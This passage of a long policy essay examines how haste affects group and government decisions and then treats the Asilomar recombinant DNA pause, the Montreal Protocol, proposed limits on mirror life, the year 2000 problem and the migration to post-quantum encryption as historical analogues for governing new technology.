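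Hurry can also make people less patient with anyone who disagrees. Arie Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, describes an experiment that he and Donna Webster published in 1991. Groups of scouts in Tel Aviv had to choose whether to hold a working camp at a comfortable kibbutz with swimming pools or at a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The scouts were idealists and overwhelmingly preferred the desert. In each group, one scout of average popularity had secretly agreed to argue either for the majority view or against it.

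The other scouts judged the dissenter more harshly the closer the argument came to the deadline. Timing did not significantly affect how they judged a scout who agreed with them. When the experimenters postponed the deadline, a dissenter who spoke late still lost standing, but less of it.

In follow-up experiments at the University of Maryland, Kruglanski and Webster used background noise instead of a deadline, on the theory that both make people eager to finish. Noise made students rate a dissenter lower when the group had to agree unanimously, but not when a majority could decide. This suggests that majority rule is a fairly easy remedy, because a group that can outvote a dissenter has less reason to silence one. However, both experiments measured opinions of the dissenter, not the quality of the decision.

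Some evidence suggests that time pressure affects some team members more than others. In an experiment with 142 four-person teams, Kearney (2022, *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*) found that time pressure harmed mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams because members of the mixed teams withdrew from the work.

### When a deadline helps

A deadline can also stop people from wasting time. Karau and Kelly proposed in 1992 that time pressure makes a group concentrate on whatever seems most relevant to its task, so that moderate pressure reduces distraction but heavy pressure makes members overlook facts whose relevance is less obvious. Bowman's review of earlier studies describes product development teams whose work was no worse under time pressure, and mock juries that deliberated in much the same way whatever their time limit.

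Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?*, studied 111 project teams at work. They found that the effect of time pressure did not steadily improve or worsen as pressure increased, and that it depended on how well leaders managed the team's schedule. In the heart rate study, the length of the discussion made no significant difference to whether groups chose well.

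*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on teams, concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance, but it distinguishes performance from productivity. Bowman's figures show why the distinction matters. The hurried groups talked for under four minutes on average and the unhurried groups for about twelve. The hurried groups made roughly one correct choice for every 14 minutes of discussion, compared with one for every 27 in the unhurried groups. By that measure, hurry nearly doubled productivity, although both sets of groups were right less often than a coin toss would have been.

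### From students to governments

These percentages do not apply to cabinets. Bowman's students had a fact sheet, a few minutes and a chance of winning $20. ExComm's members had staff, files and long experience, and they could return to a question after a night's sleep. Experimenters also know which drug is better, while nobody in ExComm knew the right answer. According to a textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, laboratory groups also usually receive more information than real ones would have.

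Hidden-profile experiments also exaggerate the problem, because the experimenters arrange the facts so that first impressions are wrong. Kelly and Karau's results suggest that hurry does no harm when first impressions are right. First impressions of a new technology are probably less likely to be right, since the people deciding have little experience to base them on.

The mechanism itself seems more likely to apply, because governments also divide facts among people who don't talk to each other. In 1946, for example, American military planners counted on nearly 200 atomic bombs that did not exist. The experiments support the claim that hurry usually reduces how much of its own knowledge a group uses, but they can't show how much worse a government would decide in a week than in a month.

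### Laws made quickly

Legislatures can save time by negotiating in private. A proposed European Union law can go through three readings, but since 1999 the European Parliament and the member governments have been able to adopt it after the first. They usually do this by agreeing on the text beforehand in trilogues, which are closed meetings between a few negotiators. They negotiated the AI Act this way. Reh, Héritier and colleagues (2013), in *The Informal Politics of Legislation*, studied all 797 laws that the two sides negotiated between mid-1999 and mid-2009. By the second half of that period, about 80 percent ended in early agreements of this kind.

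The use of early agreements depended on the number of participants, the legislators' workload and the complexity of the law, and it grew as negotiators became used to the practice. Important and contested laws were also passed this way. Busy institutions had therefore made a fast procedure normal without an emergency to justify it. The study shows that most members of the Parliament and nearly all of the public lost the chance to watch the main bargaining, but it does not show that the resulting laws were worse.

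In emergencies, legislators sometimes add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. In principle, this lets them reconsider a rushed decision carefully later. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In 2001, Britain's Parliament took about a month to pass a law letting the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Parliament renewed the power twice before the country's highest court ruled in December 2004 that it breached human rights.

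Legislators also renew laws that work, so renewal alone does not prove that the later review failed. But in the British case, judges found a fault that had remained after two scheduled reviews. A sunset clause guarantees another vote, but by then ministers and police have come to rely on the power. These cases are also famous, so they are a poor guide to how sunset clauses usually work.

### Britain in early 2020

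The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported in November 2025 on how the country's four governments made decisions during the pandemic. It summed up their response as "too little, too late". The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that all four governments failed to appreciate the threat in early 2020, partly because the health department gave misleading assurances and many people believed that Britain was well prepared. It adds that by the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one.

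The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cited modelling that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many infected people when the lockdown starts. The estimate of deaths depends on the model's assumptions, including how much people would have stayed at home without a law.

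Most of the lost time went on recognising the problem, which left too little for planning the response. None of the four governments began the lockdown with a strategy for ending it, and none paid enough attention to a possible second wave. They also did not examine closely enough how closing schools would affect children. Officials could have worked on all three questions in February, when a lockdown was still only a possibility, without committing anyone to using one.

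The Inquiry had the advantage of hindsight, and Hallett acknowledged that ministers often had no good option. It rejected the criticism that ministers were wrong to impose the lockdown in March, because by then they had clear and compelling advice to do so.

Parliament had little part in these decisions. The House of Commons passed the Coronavirus Act through all its stages in a single day, with a two-year sunset clause. Ministers made the lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, and the Commons did not debate them until May. The Inquiry called for more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers. It also called for open recruitment of experts to the government's scientific advisory group, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025).

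### Haste, secrecy and narrow membership

Real decisions usually combine haste with secrecy or a narrow membership, so it is hard to tell which caused the harm. The two best-supported harms of haste itself come from experiments, which can separate these factors. Bowman varied time pressure independently of who was in the group and what facts they had, so hurry itself explains why the hurried groups chose worse. Kruglanski and Webster found that deadlines made people less tolerant of dissent.

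Missing knowledge causes harm even without a deadline. More than half of Bowman's unhurried groups still chose the wrong drug, and Tetlock and colleagues traced bad decisions to structure and procedure more than to threat. The Interim Committee of 1945 had no member of Congress, and another month would not have changed that.

The effect of secrecy is harder to judge because secrecy can provide time. Robert Kennedy's remark about 24 hours also included the condition "If our deliberations had been publicized". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) leaves that condition out. It imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and quotes Kennedy to show that the decisions would have been different. Kennedy did believe that less time would have changed the decisions, but he also believed that privacy had protected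 the discussion. He had reason to, since some Republican politicians were already calling for military action against Cuba before anyone had found the missiles. None of the experiments above compared secret with public deliberation, so his judgement remains plausible but untested.

Six days of secrecy while a group with differing views decides what to do is also quite different from secrecy that continues afterwards. On 27 October, the president asked whether Turkey and the other NATO allies should at least learn of decisions that might get them attacked. That evening his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would soon leave Turkey. The shortage of time may explain why nobody consulted the Turkish government first, but it can't explain why American officials denied for years that there had been a deal.

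## Pausing research and agreeing a treaty: genetic engineering and the ozone layer, 1973 to 1990

Many people who argue that society can deal with a dangerous technology in time, including some who argue for pausing AI, cite two episodes from the 1970s and 1980s. In 1974, biologists put off certain experiments with a new method of combining genes, although the method had not harmed anyone. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that threatened the ozone layer, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Both efforts largely worked, but the people involved had advantages that the diplomats of 1946 lacked.

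### The pause of 1974

In November 1973, the California biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a way of joining DNA from different organisms and copying the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Biologists could now study one gene at a time, and they expected bacteria to eventually make useful human proteins such as insulin. But the usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped.

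Eight months later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method.

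The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have ignored it. Only a few laboratories had mastered the method, and most of them depended on public grants. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so nobody was giving up the work for long.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came. Most were molecular biologists, but there were also a few lawyers and some journalists. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the participants an elite group. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or the people who lived near laboratories.

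The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which allowed the meeting to finish in under four days. But this omitted a serious danger, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons. The participants could not have known about the programme, though they did know that governments had made biological weapons before.

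The organisers drafted a statement during the last night, and the participants approved it the next morning with few objections. The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, replaced the pause with four levels of containment:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
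| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism, but probably not a more harmful one | Safety cabinets for work that produces spray, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Might create an organism that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
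| High | Could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

Copying random pieces of frog DNA required low-risk containment. Monkey DNA required moderate-risk containment because it was more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. Low-risk containment was enough once the scientist had purified a piece of DNA, knew what it did and judged it harmless. Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

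Berg and colleagues expected the largest gains in safety to come from bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. This biological barrier multiplies the protection that physical containment provides. If one experiment in 1,000 leaks bacteria and one leak in 10,000 leaves survivors, only one experiment in ten million causes a lasting escape, provided the two barriers fail independently.

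They also wanted the rules to be strictest at the beginning and to change with new evidence. They conceded that the first risk estimates would be partly intuitive, and listed unknowns such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. Starting with strict rules that could be changed is close to what Collingridge later recommended. If the rules were too strict, scientists would lose some time and could then relax them, but nobody could recall an escaped organism.

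### The rules loosen

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and required periodic reviews. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that an overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting in December 1977 about relaxing the guidelines. The following October, The Harvard Crimson (1978) wrote that Harvard might have built its new high-containment laboratory in vain, because looser guidelines were due within two months. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

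New evidence justified much of the relaxation. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it carried. No outbreak followed the relaxation, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the evidence of low risk came only in the late 1970s. In 1974 nobody could have ruled out a serious accident, so it was worth pausing for seven months to find out more.

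### The Cambridge citizens' board

The day the federal guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing on Harvard's plans for the laboratory. At another hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created a review board to advise on whether the work should go ahead.

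The city manager chose ordinary citizens for the review board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. The members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a doctor and a scholar of urban development, according to Cambridge Day, and none had done biological research. Cambridge Day counts seven members, and other histories count eight.

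The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* records 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 the members unanimously found that the research could proceed safely under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted a complete ban. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that when the council rejected a ban in February, he joined the other councillors in voting the board's proposals into law.

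Including the public did delay research. The pause was meant to last three months but lasted seven, and scientists who already had suitable laboratories lost that time. The pause mattered less to Harvard's new laboratory, where construction delayed work for much longer than the citizens did. A city committee was still inspecting that laboratory in October 1978.

There is little sign that quality suffered. The Harvard Crimson found that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, were both impressed by the board. The board's conclusion was close to what most scientists wanted, but one thing the citizens added was more attention to the people who handled the bacteria. The scientists at Asilomar had made the head of each laboratory responsible for informing and training the staff. Cambridge went further and required each institution's safety committee to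 include a representative of the technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine.

A more serious doubt is whether the board members judged the evidence or the presentation. Cambridge Day writes that the scientists who favoured the research had both the more polished argument and the data on their side. We therefore can't tell which persuaded the board. A case in which the better speakers were wrong would have been a harder test of the members' judgement.

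Unlike the public consultations that Genus and Stirling criticise, the board had real influence, because the council had stopped the riskier work until it reported. The board also had one fairly narrow question and no outside deadline. The Cambridge case is therefore good evidence that lay people can handle a technical decision in a few months, but weak evidence about what they could do in a few days.

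### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and did not burn or poison people, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous. CFCs would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break off chlorine atoms. Chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃):

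Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Consumers began to avoid them, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada and the Nordic countries took similar steps. Then progress slowed. Other uses kept growing, and the scientific estimates became more reassuring. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 percent. Its estimate rose to 16 percent in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

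Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 percent. No model had predicted this, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds. Years of refinement had made their estimates more precise, but like the CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb, they still omitted the most important factor.

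Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, air currents or solar activity had caused the ozone hole, and that day a NASA aircraft over Antarctica was collecting some of the clearest evidence that chlorine was responsible. But the negotiators knew more than people often suggest. They had deliberately set the hole aside and relied on Molina and Rowland's general theory, which laboratory work and stratospheric measurements supported well.

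The first version of the treaty was too weak to stop chlorine from building up. Its main strength was a procedure for changing it:

1. Expert panels report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the available technology and its cost.
2. Governments use these reports to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification.
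3. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.
4. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses both suppliers and customers.
5. Poorer countries with low consumption received ten extra years. Since 1990, a fund financed by richer countries has paid the additional cost of switching.

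The deadline for richer countries moved quickly:

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

China and India had refused to join without financial help, and both joined within two years of the agreement on the fund. Every country in the United Nations has now ratified the Protocol, but there has been some cheating. In 2018, American scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, which countries claimed to have stopped making, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, so the monitoring worked, although detection took about six years.

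In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because the chemicals stay in the air so long. CFC-12 has an average lifetime of about a century, so roughly 61 percent of what is in the air today will still be there in fifty years.

The treaty came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which had opened within about a decade of the first warning, but the rest of the planet had much more time. In a simulation that Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA published in 2009, CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year and destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Thirteen years from warning to treaty was therefore fast enough to avoid the worst outcome, though governments did not know in 1974 that they had that long.

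### How much easy conditions helped

Sceptics are largely right that the research pause succeeded because few people had to agree, since only a few dozen laboratories could have broken it. They are only partly right to say the same about ozone. Thousands of firms used CFCs, but a small number of chemical companies made them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could therefore limit production without policing every refrigerator. Keeping other countries from starting their own production was harder, and the trade rules and the fund were designed to prevent it.

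The claim that substitutes were already available is only partly true. Substitutes existed for spray cans in 1978, but most of those for refrigeration and electronics were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. The treaty created that market. Negotiators needed good reason to believe that substitutes were possible, and had it, but did not wait for finished products.

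The biologists of 1974 lost little by delaying their research, because they had no products to sell. Their restraint weakened once they were racing to make insulin. In 1977, a San Francisco team put the insulin gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the material. The following year, Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard took its experiments with the human gene to a British military laboratory because American rules required such high containment. Cutting CFCs was more expensive than pausing research, but American officials calculated that the skin cancers avoided would be worth far more than the expense, a return that few international agreements offer governments.

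Critics also complain that the scientists at Asilomar were protecting their freedom from outsiders. This is a fair criticism of who took part, since biologists chose the questions and wrote the answers, and the agency that enforced the rules also funded the research. When Congress considered several bills to regulate the work in 1977, many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. But the rules turned out to be stricter than the risk required, so self-interest explains the safety standards less well than it explains what the organisers left off the agenda.

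### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to agree much earlier on limits for mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. All known life uses "left-handed" amino acids and "right-handed" sugars. Mirror bacteria would use only the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses and amoebae that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in many species and spread irreversibly. Two of the 38 estimated in Think Global Health that someone could build one in 10 to 30 years. Some of the group had been working towards this themselves, including Kate Adamala. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that she can now list the steps needed to build a mirror cell, and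 that none depends on an unlikely breakthrough.

The estimate has not shortened over time. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026) gave it as another 10 to 30 years in July, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, gave the same range in November. Forecasters of the Soviet bomb also kept repeating "five years". A range this wide can be repeated two years later and still be right, but anyone planning by it should count from 2024 unless there is evidence that progress has slowed.

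Asilomar's main remedy would not work for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make them dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but an article in Think Global Health argues that someone with moderate training could remove this safeguard once the organism existed, so nobody should build it. Little would be lost, because mirror bacteria appear to have few benefits, a contrast with nuclear weapons that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) draws. Mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, are more useful because they last longer in the body and could make good drugs.

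It is harder to decide which steps towards a mirror cell to forbid. Much of the argument concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that assembles proteins. It could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but a mirror cell would also need one. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be drawn well short of a mirror bacterium, so that crossing it slightly would not put the world at risk. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger. He says that some mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Scientists can test both claims without building anything alive, and some funders are paying for such work.

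By late 2026, these efforts had produced a good deal of agreement but very little law:

- In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist still pursuing it.
- A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and two foundations said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, according to the news site ECOticias.
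- In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to set "red lines".
- In July 2026, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

The American rule on mirror life is a footnote to a much broader policy on dangerous microbes. It doesn't ban privately funded work, which a working group is to consider, and it leaves most purely computational design alone. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that microbiologists have attacked the wider policy for obstructing research on infectious disease. A later government could therefore drop the rule for reasons unrelated to mirror life. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* that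 no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

Some diplomats take the Montreal Protocol as a model. At a 2026 training week in Geneva, a participant asked how the rest of the world could hold the few countries able to do this research to their promises. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that two speakers cited the Protocol as an agreement that lasted because everyone benefited. That explanation leaves out the trade rules and the fund, which have no obvious equivalent for an organism that nobody sells. It also leaves out the thirteen years the Protocol took. A treaty that took as long from the 2024 warning would arrive at the end of 2037, three years after the earliest date in the scientists' range and seventeen before the latest. Legal limits on selling genome-length pieces of mirror DNA, another option that BBC Science Focus describes, could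 probably come sooner, because a country can regulate its own suppliers without waiting for a treaty.

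## Deadlines known in advance: the year 2000 problem and the replacement of encryption

Programmers facing the year 2000 problem knew their deadline to the second, unlike the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, who did not know how long they could wait to protect the ozone layer. Most large organisations still started their year 2000 repairs late, and so little went wrong that people have argued ever since about whether the danger was real. The engineers now replacing much of the world's encryption have a harder task, because their deadline depends on when someone builds a quantum computer that can break it, and nobody is known to have done so. In 2026, AI systems also began to find weaknesses in encryption that can be exploited without a quantum computer.

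### Two missing digits

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers commonly stored a year as two digits. In 1999, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Some programs would then stop, while others would drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Lists sorted by date would also put 2000 before 1999. Programs that handled future dates failed before 2000, for example when shops' machines rejected cards that expired that year.

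The American programmer Bob Bemer noticed the fault in the late 1950s while working on genealogical records, and published a warning in 1971. Few managers acted, which was defensible for a long time because two-digit years saved money and most programs written in 1971 would presumably be gone by 2000. But many of them survived, and new programs had to exchange dates with old ones, so the two-digit year spread. The US Social Security Administration started work on the problem in 1989. The problem drew wider attention after the consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade paper *Computerworld* in 1993. Most large organisations began serious work between 1995 and 1997, about 25 years after Bemer's article and about four years before the deadline.

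Programmers could rewrite every year with four digits, which was thorough but slow. A quicker repair, called windowing, made the program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This only postponed the fault, and a few systems that had used 2020 as the dividing year failed in January 2020. Changing the code was usually easier than finding every date in millions of lines of it, often without documentation, and then testing whether the repaired system still worked with everyone else's.

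### Deciding what to repair first

US federal agencies listed about 6,400 "mission-critical" systems and repaired those first. The White House told the agencies to finish by March 1999, nine months early, to leave time for testing. About 92 percent of the systems were ready by then, and 99.9 percent by mid-December.

Many organisations also depended on information that other firms were reluctant to give. A hospital needed to know whether its monitors would work, but the manufacturer's lawyers often advised silence, since a wrong assurance could lead to a lawsuit. In October 1998, Congress limited firms' liability for good-faith statements about the problem and let competitors share information without breaching antitrust law. In Britain, a government body called Action 2000 published colour-coded ratings of the readiness of electricity, water and other essential industries. The International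 Y2K Cooperation Center, which opened in early 1999 with money from the World Bank, helped governments exchange the same kind of information.

The consultancy Gartner produced the most quoted forecast of the cost of fixing the year 2000 problem, $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. These figures are rough, partly because firms that replaced ageing computers could count the full cost as year 2000 spending.

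Very little failed on 1 January 2000. An American spy satellite system could not process its data for several hours and ran at reduced capacity for a few days. Radiation monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a tape that appeared to be 100 years overdue. In May, staff at a hospital in Sheffield discovered a much more serious fault. A computer had been miscalculating the ages of pregnant women and had given more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Some who were carrying a baby with the condition were told that their risk was low.

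### Was the money wasted?

Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing later than the United States and Britain and spent far less, but they also had few year 2000 failures. Many small firms that did nothing had few failures too, as did American schools, even though only about 28 percent of the schools had their critical systems ready by September 1999. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

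Defenders of the effort reply that Italian and Russian institutions had less to repair because they relied less on old, custom-built software, and that a small firm with three office computers could correct the date by hand. Late starters also benefited from other people's spending, because once an American software company had corrected its product, customers everywhere received the correction. Programmers had also found many real faults in testing, including some that would have stopped payments.

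A quiet New Year's Day can't settle whether the danger was exaggerated, because a quiet day was likely either way. If its chance was 90 percent with a serious danger and successful repairs, and 99 percent with an exaggerated danger, someone who started with even odds should raise the chance of exaggeration only from 50 to 52 percent. Unrepaired systems are much better evidence. If an unrepaired system had a 30 percent chance of getting through a serious danger and a 95 percent chance of getting through an exaggerated one, the same person should move from 50 to 76 percent when it survives.

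The Italian comparison therefore deserves weight, though less than the sum implies, because Italy was using software that others had repaired. It is also better evidence about whether the last billion dollars was worth spending than about whether the first was. Repairing the large old systems that paid benefits and moved money between banks was probably worthwhile. Searching for faulty chips in lifts, pumps and factory equipment, a problem that alarmed many people in 1998, probably cost much more than it saved. A government could not easily have known in 1996 which work was worthwhile, but by 1999 it had plenty of test results to help it judge.

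### Mosca's inequality

A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. In 1994, the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that lets strangers communicate securely over the internet. This encryption includes RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve encryption. Today's quantum computers are far too small to break either.

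Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once a machine exists, so the danger begins before the machine does. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this with three quantities. Data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and the machine arrives in z years. An organisation that starts today sends its last message under the old encryption in year y. That message has to stay secret until year x + y. If

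x + y > z

then somebody with the machine will be able to read some of the data while it still matters. In terms of the preparation window, the window closes x years before the machine arrives.

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years (x = 10), replacing the encryption takes seven years (y = 7), and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in year 12 (z = 12). The last vulnerable message, sent in year 7, must stay secret until year 17, five years after the machine arrives. Messages sent between year 2 and year 7 are exposed, because they use the old encryption and must still be secret when the machine arrives.

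Nobody knows z, so suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 24 years. The organisation is late if z is under 17, which has a probability of 9/16, or 56 percent. The shortfall could be as long as nine years, in which case two years of messages already sent can no longer be protected. The average shortfall over the whole range is about 2.5 years. Even without a better estimate of z, finishing the replacement in four years instead of seven lowers the chance of being late to 38 percent and cuts the average shortfall by more than half, to 1.1 years.

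Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are usually less urgent. An attacker can't forge one until the machine exists, so x is effectively zero. The exceptions are products such as satellites and cars, which may have to rely on the same built-in key for fifteen years or more.

### The official dates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result. Governments have since been bringing their deadlines forward.

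A 2022 presidential memorandum set a 2035 target for the federal government. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, set earlier dates for the most important civilian systems. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, issued two days later, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies how to rank their systems, much as agencies had ranked theirs in the 1990s. High-impact systems come first, along with those holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a separate rule for national security systems and Google's own target.

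| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Key establishment (agreeing on a secret key) in priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures in priority systems | End of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| UK organisations (2025 guidance) | Priority systems, then everything | 2031, then 2035 |
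| EU members (2025 roadmap) | High-risk uses, then most others | End of 2030, then 2035 |

Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, covers 24 jurisdictions and describes regulators repeatedly choosing earlier deadlines for replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break. One reason is that such a computer may not need to be as large as people thought. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that it would take fewer than a million.

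By Mosca's inequality, the new American deadlines are still too late for long-lived secrets. Vought writes that a machine able to break current encryption may arrive "in the coming decade". If it arrives in 2036, an agency that meets the 2030 deadline exactly will have spent about four years sending messages that can't be kept secret for ten years.

### How far the replacement has got

Post-quantum key establishment has spread much faster than post-quantum signatures. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) reports that over 35 percent of non-automated secure web traffic used post-quantum encryption. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support ML-KEM, the new key-establishment standard, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a review in which the research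 organisation MITRE also found that signatures have spread much more slowly.

The web figure overstates overall progress. A few companies can update most of the world's browsers without their users noticing, though each connection then sends 2,272 bytes instead of 64. Nobody can update pump controllers, identity cards or banks' private software this way. Under Vought's timetable, federal agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 mainly finding out where they use the old encryption.

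### Attacks that need no quantum computer

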